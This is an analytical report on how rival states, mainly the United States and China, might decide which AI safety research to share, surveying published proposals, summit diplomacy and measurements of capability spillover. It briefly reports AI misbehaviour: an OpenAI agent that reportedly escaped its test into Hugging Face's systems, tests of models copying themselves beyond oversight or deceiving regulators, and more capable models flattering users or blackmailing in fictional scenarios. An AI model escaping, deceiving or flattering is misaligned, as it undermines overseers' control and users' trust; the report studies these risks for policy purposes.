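# Criteria for sharing technical AI safety research between rival states

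## What rival states already share and what they guard

Technical AI safety research is work in computer science, engineering and mathematics that aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems safer or easier to govern. Researchers publish much of it, but companies and governments keep some of it private. Deciding what to share is hardest between rival states, which compete for power and expect they may come into conflict. In this report, these are mostly the United States and China. Each would suffer if the other lost control of a powerful AI system, or if criminals used either country's models to attack hospitals and power grids. But sharing safety research may also strengthen a rival's economy or army.

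A single method can protect everyone and also strengthen a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's preferences between answers. It makes the model better at refusing harmful requests, but also better at following ordinary instructions. Sharing a method for checking how much computing power someone has used probably helps a rival much less. Proposals for telling such cases apart are mostly based on whether the research adds to what AI systems can do (its "capability spillover"), whether it addresses a danger both states want to prevent, and whether it shifts power from one to the other.

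### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It starts as a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on at least billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are random at first. The developer has the network predict each next fragment of a vast quantity of text from the fragments before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the predictions better. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. By the end, the network can plausibly continue almost any text and has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming.

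Engineers call that stage pre-training. In the next stage, post-training, they turn the network into something people can use. They first train it on examples of good answers, then score its own attempts and adjust the weights towards those that scored well. With human feedback, the score usually comes from a second model that has learned which of two answers people tend to prefer. In mathematics or programming, software can often check the answer directly. Post-training gives a model many of its safeguards and also much of its skill at long tasks, which is one reason the two are hard to separate.

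A trained model's weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware without paying to train it again. They can also retrain it to remove its refusals. A research paper gives away much less, because its reader still needs chips, data and engineers to use it.

Safety researchers produce several quite different things around this process:

- Alignment research yields training methods for making a system pursue the goals its developer intends. These methods act on the model itself, so the overlap with general usefulness is often large.
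- Evaluation research yields tests of what a model can do or tends to do, techniques for drawing out its best performance, and results. A government could share a test and keep the results secret.
- Interpretability research yields explanations of a model's behaviour from its internal computations, along with software for finding the relevant parts and sometimes changing them.
- Verification research yields technical means of checking whether a claim about a model, its training or its hardware is true.

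Bucknall and colleagues use an example from earlier work to distinguish evaluation from verification. An evaluator might try to discover what data a model was trained on, while a verifier receives the model and a dataset and has to confirm or refute the claim that the developer trained the model on that dataset. The verifier may learn nothing about the model beyond whether the claim is true.

### Ways of sharing

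"Cooperation" covers arrangements that carry very different risks. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" for parties that acknowledge shared views or pursue agreed goals independently and in parallel. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a common intention to guide AI towards good uses but set up no joint effort to act on it. They use "collaboration" for parties that pursue shared goals jointly, as the American and British AI safety institutes, both government bodies, did when they tested a model together. They acknowledge that scholars have not settled on how to use these words.

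Two rival governments can coordinate without sharing any techniques. For example, each could promise to test its companies' models before release and then do so in its own way. Collaboration carries risks because it brings the two sides' people, code or machines into contact. One side may learn about the other's systems, or may plant a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in software they have built together.

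It also matters who receives the work. Open publication reaches allies, companies and criminals as well as the rival, and it lets outside researchers find mistakes. A private transfer to one government can keep dangerous details away from non-state actors, and the sender can ask for something in return. But it gives the rival government something others lack, and few people can check the work. Bucknall and colleagues recount a Cold War precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States benefited from a lower risk of accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. AI safety methods are not always so easy to separate from the underlying technology.

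### Scientific and commercial ties

Most of the visible sharing between the United States and China takes place in universities, through open publication. American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other pair of countries do, and the pattern extends to AI safety. Bucknall and colleagues charted AI safety papers by researchers at American organisations and found that China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most frequent source of foreign co-authors, and remained so in every later year with complete data.

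These figures support few other conclusions. A large majority of the American papers had no foreign co-author, so China leads only among the minority that did. A paper with both British and Chinese co-authors counts once for each country, so the national shares cannot be added together. The series leaves out 2023 and 2024 as incomplete, so it ends before the two governments first discussed AI at a summit. It also goes by the country of the author's organisation, so a Chinese citizen at an American university counts as American. Co-authorship measures only published joint work. It does not show what companies or governments share in private, or whether a paper helped anyone build a safer or stronger system.

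Chinese and American scientists also contributed to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* of May 2024. The British government led this review of existing research, and thirty countries contributed to it.

Commercial ties go back further, and both sides benefited from them. Microsoft opened a research institute in China in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team there under Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train networks with many more layers and greatly advanced the field. Bucknall and colleagues tell this history partly as a caution, because American ventures like this also significantly boosted China's technology industry.

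### What the two states guard

The United States restricts hardware most firmly, limiting exports of the advanced chips needed for frontier training with the stated aim of preserving an American lead. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced that Chinese buyers could get under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. That same week the Commerce Department tightened access further, including to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi, in CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, attributed the reported absence of any H200 shipments by May to China's own restrictions on purchases.

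American companies also guard what their models produce. In a distillation attack, someone sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers, copying part of its ability without access to the weights. Three major American developers have reported such attacks, according to CSIS. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that a White House memo by the science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. These are one side's accusations, but they affect what that side is willing to share. The size of the American lead does too. Williams and Badgi put it at months rather than years, so American officials have reason to worry about even a modest transfer of know-how.

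### What the governments wrote down and what officials said

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, though the two governments described the agreement differently. The White House wrote of improving AI safety through government talks. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2023), the Chinese statement was vaguer, listing AI beside subjects such as counter-narcotics. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for talks devoted to AI. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

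Donald Trump discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May covers aircraft, beef, soybeans and rare earths, but does not mention AI. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent had already said the same, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. For some months, the agreement appeared in an official Chinese statement and in American remarks.

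ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly matching passages from the texts both governments issued after the Washington summit in September. Each passage announces a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel through which the two states can contact each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, though researchers usually reserve the term for systems far beyond human ability. Neither passage commits either state to share research. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear which incidents would call for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

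The most direct official reference to sharing safety methods came from Bessent alone. In prepared remarks in New York on 10 November, nine days before the presidents met, he said the United States expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

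Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's account, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent went further on American television the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human. VOA, the American state broadcaster, noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote of human control in general and named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*,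 a Czech report. Neither Reuters nor VOA mentioned any exchange of testing practices in these reports on the meeting.

In his APEC speech, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and anything meant to "control or stifle" it, though he conceded that the technology had some bad elements and needed watching. Before the September summit, he had written that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). His position rules out a binding international regime for as long as he holds it. It does not obviously rule out sharing research, since two governments can compare test methods or warn each other of an accident without regulating any company. But the purpose of a jointly developed verification method is less clear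 if there will be no agreed limits to verify.

As of early December, the presidents were next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expected the meeting to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in Miami, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a pact on common AI standards at the Manchester summit in November 2027. He will probably avoid any substantive move in Miami and begin with private talks, according to a Politico analysis relayed in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

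## Published lists of research proposed for sharing

Since 2024, researchers in the West and China have published several lists of AI topics the two sides could discuss or work on together. Some authors started from the harm that sharing could do and excluded topics that seemed to risk it. Others looked for concerns or goals the two sides already had in common. The two methods lead to different recommendations.

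### Lists that start from the risks of sharing

Guest and Williams (2024) wrote *Topics for track IIs* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They asked what American and Chinese experts could discuss without leaking sensitive information in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries. They screened topics for two harms. The first, "proliferation", occurs when a participant learns how to build AI with stronger offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities. The second, "unintended capabilities disclosure", occurs when participants learn, against a government's wishes, how capable its country's systems already are. A rival with that knowledge could target a weakness, or act more boldly because it is less uncertain about what it faces.

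Even a conversation about good practice can reveal capabilities. If someone mentions that a company has started testing its models for a particular danger, listeners may conclude that the models now pose that danger. Guest and Williams are less sure that such leaks would speed up a race to build stronger AI, because formal models of technology races give conflicting results. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more information about rivals makes a race more dangerous. In a later model, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found this effect only where a small lead greatly raises a developer's chance of finishing first.

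Most of the topics that passed the screen concern governance, such as how companies test models before release, how countries regulate them and which "red lines" no developer should cross. The technical list is short:

- Multi-agent safety research aims to keep AI systems safe when they interact with each other. Guest and Williams consider it especially suited to joint work, because failures can arise between systems that different parties control. They cite the 2010 "flash crash" in financial markets as an early example.
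- Power aversion methods would stop a system from gathering money or influence that nobody told it to seek.
- Anomaly detection identifies when a system is behaving unusually, perhaps because it has received an input very different from its training data.
- Evaluations of "evasive" capabilities test whether a system could escape human oversight, for instance by copying itself to a server outside its developer's control.

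Guest and Williams warn that each of these methods may depend on details of the system it was made for, so explaining the method could reveal those details. They leave evaluations of offensive capabilities, such as knowledge of how to build bioweapons, off the list. Evaluators often use prompting or extra training to bring out the capability they are testing for, and a rival could use the same techniques to acquire it. They find it harder to imagine a rival weaponizing an AI system's ability to evade oversight, though they concede that research on evasive capabilities might help anyone trying to build better AI agents.

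They based these judgements on argument and earlier literature. They did not consider whether attending a dialogue exposes participants to spying, or how much risk of a leak a government should accept in return for fewer accidents.

A year later, Bucknall and colleagues proposed a broader framework with four risks. Joint research could advance the global frontier of AI capabilities, including harmful ones, and could improve a rival's strategic capabilities relative to those of the leading state. It could also expose sensitive information about other strategic technology. For example, researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate the damage AI-enabled cyberattacks might do to it. Finally, joint research could give a partner the opportunity to do deliberate harm, for instance by misusing shared computers.

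Bucknall and colleagues then rated four areas of research against these risks: verification, evaluation, protocols (agreed written procedures, such as company safety frameworks or rules for reporting incidents) and infrastructure (shared software and computing power). Protocols had the lowest ratings, with "minimal" risk on all four counts. Verification was "minimal" on the first two and "minimal/moderate" on the others. Infrastructure was half a step worse than verification on every count, while evaluation was half a step worse on three and the same as verification on the risk of deliberate harm. They concluded that verification and protocols are less challenging areas for cooperation than the other two.

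These differences are small. The authors rated no area above "moderate" on any risk and give no scoring rule, so a reader who judged one or two cells differently could reorder the list. They write that their ranking is no reason to avoid cooperation on infrastructure or evaluation, that there may be other risks, and that they were not trying to settle which areas are most suitable.

The paper also did not examine the specific benefits of cooperation in each area. This matters a good deal for protocols, because writing down what both sides already know gives little away but may also teach them little. The paper covered areas where cooperation was emerging or had prominent advocates, so it did not rate alignment techniques or interpretability separately. None of its 22 authors listed a Chinese institution, so the ratings are a largely Western estimate of the risks of cooperation.

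### Lists that start from common ground

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for topics on which the United States and China already seem to agree. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies, company white papers and papers announcing new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its domestic audience. Bilingual researchers read each document line by line and labelled passages by the risk or governance approach they discussed, producing 430 quotations. Two authors independently judged how far the two countries' documents agreed on each topic, then discussed their differences until they reached a consensus.

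They found strong agreement on two risks: that AI systems may be unreliable, and that users may know too little about how a system works. Agreement was also strong on two approaches to governance: using AI itself to improve safety, and bringing different groups together to discuss it. Agreement was moderate on dangerous capabilities, interpretability, robustness, cybersecurity and bias, and on approaches such as model evaluations, outside audits and watermarks for AI-generated content. It was weak on privacy, information disclosure and risk assessments. The weak agreement on risk assessments is a difficulty for Bucknall and colleagues, who consider methods of assessing risk to be among the safest protocols to develop together.

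Two countries can use the same term for different concerns. American and Chinese documents both mention chemical hazards, for example. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model adds to what someone could already do with the internet, while a Chinese state-linked research institute listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Positions also changed quickly. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft and removed the reference in a later one.

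The sample is also uneven. Thirteen of the Chinese documents came from companies, compared with three of the American ones. Nine documents from the American executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations, many of them from Biden's order, which Donald Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that some American aims have survived changes of president, including an active role in setting global standards. That may be right, but their results describe official and corporate language in early 2024 better than they describe current American policy.

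Their recommendations match topics to forums:

- The two governments would discuss how to evaluate models for capabilities that matter to national security, and how to keep advanced AI from non-state actors.
- Standards bodies would work on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), keeping to the safety of commercial products.
- Industry groups would bring Chinese companies into work on tracing AI-generated content.
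- Track II dialogues would take up newer ideas, such as using AI to evaluate other AI systems.

The first of these would bring governments close to the subject that Guest and Williams excluded from their list. The two positions are compatible if officials discuss which dangers to test for and which results should count as alarming, but do not share their elicitation techniques. Siddiqui and colleagues do not make this distinction. They do warn that common ground on a topic does not prove that dialogue would be most valuable there.

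Scientists from both countries have also drawn up a list together. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities following an April 2025 conference in Singapore with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. An eight-member committee, including Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, drafted it from existing research agendas and revised it over several rounds of comments. Contributors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, among others, but took part as individuals.

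Song and colleagues use the term "areas of mutual interest" for research and information that developers would themselves benefit from sharing widely. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information. In their view, some safety advances give little competitive advantage, and every company and country suffers when an AI system causes a serious accident or helps criminals. They apply the term to risk thresholds, records of serious incidents, lessons about which risk-management frameworks work, and some research on dangerous capabilities. For instance, a country might warn others that a new system could help criminals anywhere, but they note that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share.

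The aviation comparison works best for incident reports, because describing a failure seldom reveals how to build a better aircraft. It is weaker for research that acts on the model itself. Most of the priorities in the *Singapore Consensus*, including interpretability and methods for controlling very powerful systems, carry no such label. Song and colleagues say they have not marked every example, so a missing label does not mean they oppose sharing that research.

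The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, have gone further in naming what no one should build. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, participants called for coordinated global action in a statement from Ditchley, England, and later agreed in Beijing on red lines that include AI systems copying themselves autonomously and deceiving regulators. At a later dialogue in Venice, participants highlighted research on verifying claims about AI systems as a possible area of cooperation, according to Bucknall and colleagues. This research complements the red lines, because a state that accepts one will want a way to check that its rival respects it.

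### Proposals from Tsinghua University

In January 2024, shortly after Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua published a list of possible topics. Their article is available in CSIS's English translation as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. They expected more agreement on social problems than on military ones, and little chance of arms control in the short term. They proposed that the two countries exchange experience of governing AI at home, compare methods and standards for identifying AI-generated video and text, and act together against crime and terrorism. They also wanted both sides to avoid misusing export controls, a proposal aimed at Washington. They thought warnings that super-intelligent AI could wipe out humanity had a touch of science fiction.

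By September 2026 another Tsinghua scholar, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), was taking failures of advanced AI much more seriously. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) considered misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, starting with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. The two governments could agree on categories of critical infrastructure to protect, or on voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities, and could make their watermarking technologies compatible. On malfunctions of frontier systems, Xiao saw room for the two sides to converge on evaluation methods, testing before release and incident reporting, with a joint technical group that meets regularly.

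Xiao also suggested that relevant agencies designate emergency contacts for AI. Governments have the authority to manage a crisis, but much of the expertise is in companies and universities, so a modest arrangement seemed a more practical start. Later that month, the two governments announced their channel for AI incidents.

Xiao asks whether cooperation would be practical and benefit both sides. Xiao does not screen for capability spillover and sees the main obstacles as political rather than technical, recommending, for instance, that governments avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue. Neither Tsinghua article can be taken as China's negotiating position. Xiao complains that Beijing has yet to set out a clear public agenda for the talks, leaving Washington to shape much of it.

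Xiao argues for cooperation by citing a test in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a Chinese open-source model helped to contain it. Guest and Williams, in earlier Western advice, preferred sharing tests of evasion to sharing tests of attack. The event complicates that advice, because an agent that breaks out of one company's test and into another company's systems is doing both. Their distinction may still hold for tests of whether a model conceals its intentions, but it looks less reliable for tests of whether an agent can get past computer security.

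### How far the lists agree

| List | Test applied | Favoured for sharing or discussion | Held back or judged harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest and Williams | Would it strengthen a rival's AI or reveal one's own capabilities? | Governance practices; multi-agent safety; power aversion; anomaly detection; tests of evasion | Tests of offensive capabilities; methods that also make AI more useful |
| Bucknall and colleagues | Four risks of cooperation, rated by the authors | Verification; protocols | Infrastructure; evaluation |
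| Siddiqui and colleagues | Do American and Chinese documents agree? | Product-safety standards; tracing AI-generated content; talks on dangerous capabilities | National security matters, in standards talks only |
| Song and colleagues | Would developers gain by sharing it widely? | Risk thresholds; incident records; lessons on risk management; some warnings of dangerous capabilities | Methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities |
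| Wang and Zhu, translated by CSIS | Do interests and principles overlap? | Governance experience; identifying AI-generated content; action against crime and terrorism | Military arms control |
| Xiao | Is it practical and useful to both sides? | Preventing non-state misuse; evaluation methods; incident reporting; contact points | No specific research |

Methods for identifying AI-generated content have unusually wide support. Both Tsinghua articles include them, Siddiqui and colleagues recommend work on them, and Bucknall and colleagues count them as a form of verification. These methods would help against fraud and deepfakes but do little to stop a developer from losing control of a powerful system. Incident reporting also has support on both sides and is more relevant to that danger. Evaluation appears on most of the lists, but the authors disagree about which parts a state can safely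 share.

The Western lists are also not fully independent of one another. Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both the document comparison and the paper with the four risks, and Guest and Williams thank him for his input. Song and colleagues cite the four-risk paper when they introduce areas of mutual interest, and at least five of its authors contributed to *Singapore Consensus*. Agreement among collaborators is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups, though collaborators may still agree because they are right.

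Siddiqui and colleagues measured agreement in documents, while the other lists rest on expert judgement, sometimes after wide consultation. None of the researchers tested whether disclosure is safe, for example by giving a method to a capable team and measuring how much its models improved. The lists' categories are also broad. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluating a model for false or biased content need not involve sensitive knowledge, while evaluating its ability to carry out cyberattacks may. An official who approved or refused all "evaluation" research would get one of those two cases wrong.

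## Testing for capability spillover

A state tests safety research for capability spillover by assessing how much the work makes AI systems more capable or useful, as well as safer. It then shares work with little spillover and withholds the rest.

Safety research can spill over by three routes:

- It makes the model more capable, so that it can solve problems it could not solve before.
- It makes an existing model more useful, because people can more easily get it to do what it was already able to do.
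- It removes an obstacle to deployment. The model is no better at any task, but its owner is now willing to put it to work.

Guest and Williams distinguish between making a system fundamentally more capable and making it easier to steer. As an example of the first, they cite interpretability research done for safety, which seems to have helped models handle longer texts. Bucknall and colleagues add that developers might repurpose a safety advance to make a system more suitable for deployment.

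Each route to spillover needs its own test. Mathematics or programming tests would reveal a gain in capability, and instruction-following tests would reveal a gain in usefulness. Neither would show that a safety method had removed an obstacle to deployment. For example, an army might refuse to use a model that occasionally invents a target, then adopt it once a safety method fixes the fault, even though the model's average scores barely change.

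### Human feedback as an example

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example, and it spills over by all three routes. The developer trains the model towards the answers people prefer, so the same procedure can teach it to refuse requests for poison recipes or to write better code.

The gain in usefulness is the easiest to see. A pre-trained network may hold the facts needed to answer a question but respond with three more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Training on feedback teaches it few new facts, but it then answers the question, so users can get the facts it already had. The refusals also help with deployment, since a company is more willing to release a model that will not insult its customers or help someone commit a poisoning.

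In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) worried that training a model on user preferences can amount to making it more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models. Developers had collected these preferences over a broad range of tasks, including summarising texts, answering questions and writing code. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested that researchers instead model more lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge.

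A rival that learned a human feedback method could keep the procedure and change what it asks people to prefer. Guest and Williams raise this concern because a technique for steering a model also helps its owner build more useful offensive systems.

### The criterion of minimal externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika call the side effect a "capabilities externality". In their example, a researcher wants to raise model A's score on some measure of safety. The result might be model B, which is safer by that measure and no more capable in general, or model C, which scores higher on both. Model B is the clearer improvement, because greater general ability can prevent accidents but can also cause more harm. Their examples of general ability include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and making a series of decisions well.

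Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a looser standard, that research should improve the balance between safety and capability, and a stricter one, that it should leave general capability roughly unchanged. The looser standard is little help to a government deciding what to share with a rival, because the balance can improve even while capability rises substantially. Hendrycks and Mazeika were advising researchers who feared a catastrophe from AI in anyone's hands, not governments dealing with rivals. Guest and Williams later applied the idea to rivals.

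Researchers can check a method against the criterion by measuring how much it improves performance on its safety goal and how much it changes a measure that correlates with general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) or scores in Atari games. Hendrycks and Mazeika also provide a checklist, with questions such as whether the work advances tasks that the field already treats as capabilities research and whether general cognitive ability predicts the skill in humans.

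Hendrycks and Mazeika consider adversarial training, in which a developer trains an image classifier on pictures altered to fool it as badly as possible. The classifier becomes harder to attack, but it also becomes less accurate on ordinary pictures and costs considerably more to train. The method therefore has negative spillover, although other researchers had found that adversarial training could improve language models. A state could share the image method without strengthening its rival. But Hendrycks and Mazeika take a large loss of performance as evidence that developers will not adopt a method unless regulations require it, so a rival may be least likely to use the methods that are safest to share.

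### Measuring many benchmarks at once

Two years later, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika were both among the authors. They proceeded in four steps:

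1. They made a table with a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, which included school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning.
2. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate.
3. They found the table's first principal component. This is a set of weights, one for each benchmark, chosen so that the weighted sum of a model's scores varies as much as possible from model to model. The sum, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂, where each z is a rescaled score and each w its weight, became the model's capability score.
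4. They ran the same models on each safety benchmark, arranged the scores so that higher meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation with the capability score. This compares only the order of the models. It is 100% if the safest model is also the most capable and so on down the list, and −100% if the order is exactly reversed.

The single capability score captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results, so it summarizes them fairly well. It would be a poor summary if some models excelled at mathematics and others at everything else. Among the models with listed scores, it ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

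Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Their results for the chat models included:

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts; used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
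| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions; also used in research on supervision | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| RMS calibration error | Has confidence that matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
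| GCG | Resists attack text generated by an algorithm | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Avoids seeking power in text-based games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The results for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena support the complaint about human feedback, since a model can score well on "alignment with human preferences" largely by being capable. The negative figures mean that the more capable models did worse, because they flattered users more and contained more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

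Verbal arguments had been a poor guide to these results. An older test of resistance to deliberately misleading text had a correlation of 81.5%, while three tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) ranged from −28.4% to −42.8%. Researchers class all four as tests of "adversarial robustness" and justify them with similar reasoning. This gives reason to doubt the judgements of spillover made by Guest and Williams and by Bucknall and colleagues, which rest almost entirely on such reasoning.

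The figures are now out of date. The strongest models in the sample, such as Llama-3 70B, are from the first half of 2024, and developers have since changed how they train models and which requests they train them to refuse.

### Later measurements

The closest successor is *Safety, or Just Capability?* by Wang, Han and colleagues (2026). They ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that use tools and act over several steps) on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with GPQA and MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Two years earlier, Ren and colleagues had counted GPQA as a safety benchmark because it was used in research on supervision.

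The link to capability can depend on the scoring rule. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each as safe or unsafe. When the score rewarded catching unsafe records, its correlation with MMLU was 0.76. When the score counted only how many harmless records were correctly labeled safe, the correlation was 0.16, although the models and their answers were the same.

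The correlations also varied with the models tested. That second correlation had been 0.85 when Wang and colleagues tested only nine models. They also measured how well models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Among the first 21 models, more capable ones did worse, with a correlation of −0.44, but this shrank to −0.16 when they expanded the set to 40 models. The uncertainty is too great to show that the relationship changed, and they describe all their analyses as exploratory. Their study still gives a reason not to rely on a correlation from a handful of models.

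Two other benchmarks found only weak links between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which scores models' responses to human-rights scenarios, compares models from the same developer. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 added 0.71 to the capability score and lowered the safety score by 0.09. Two moves within the Gemini family added about 0.6 to capability and at most 0.11 to safety.

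Together, these results suggest that safety, as recent benchmarks measure it, does not simply follow from capability. Whether safety research has little spillover is a separate question that they do not answer.

### Why a correlation cannot settle what to share

Correlations like these describe how existing models differ from one another, but a state deciding whether to share a method needs to know how that method would change a rival's model. The invented scores below show how much a correlation across models can differ from a method's effect on one model.

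| Model | Capability | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 35 | 41 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 40 |
| D | 65 | 62 | 65 |
| E | 80 | 78 | 55 |
| C with method P | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| C with method Q | 58 | 55 | 65 |

Models A to E rank in the same order on truthfulness as on capability, so the rank correlation is 1. The rank correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability is only 0.1, since the squared differences between each model's two ranks add up to 18, and 1 − 6 × 18 ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.1. An official who saw only these two correlations would hold back research on truthfulness and share research on jailbreaks.

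The last two rows show the opposite. Method P trains model C to admit when it does not know an answer. This raises its truthfulness by 15 points without changing its capability, so the method has no spillover, even though the truthfulness benchmark tracks capability perfectly. Method Q trains the model to reason at length before answering, which helps it recognise disguised harmful requests but also solve harder problems. Its capability rises by 8 points, which is a good deal of spillover, even though the benchmark that Method Q improves hardly tracks capability at all.

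Ren and colleagues describe an example of this gap. The Brier score measures how well a model's stated probabilities fit what turns out to be true. Across language models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%. But when researchers compare several techniques on one model, the score may isolate what they want to measure, which is whether the model's confidence is justified. Ren and colleagues still do not trust a norm of holding the model constant, because researchers have dropped such norms before and the easiest way to top a popular ranking is to use a stronger model. That objection is weaker for a government testing a method in private, since it is not competing for a place in a ranking.

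The before-and-after comparison that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend is therefore closer to what a state needs. Ideally, it would use a model similar to the rival's and include tests of usefulness as well as exams. The correlations can also help predict which safety properties will improve without shared research, since a property that closely tracks capability will probably improve as the rival's models do.

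### The objection that everything spills over

Fixing almost any dangerous fault in a system also makes it easier to deploy. A model that invents fewer facts or misreads fewer instructions, for example, is both safer and more valuable. Guest and Williams concede that many technical safety insights would probably improve a rival's capabilities at least somewhat. A state that refused to share anything with spillover would have little left to share except methods that make systems worse.

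The usual reply is to count only what the rival gains beyond what it already knows or could learn from public sources. Suppose method Q raises a model's capability score from 50 to 58, but the rival's engineers could reach 57 with published methods. Sharing Q then adds one point rather than eight. If they would have discovered Q themselves in six months, the rival gains that point only six months early. How much one point matters also depends on which state is ahead.

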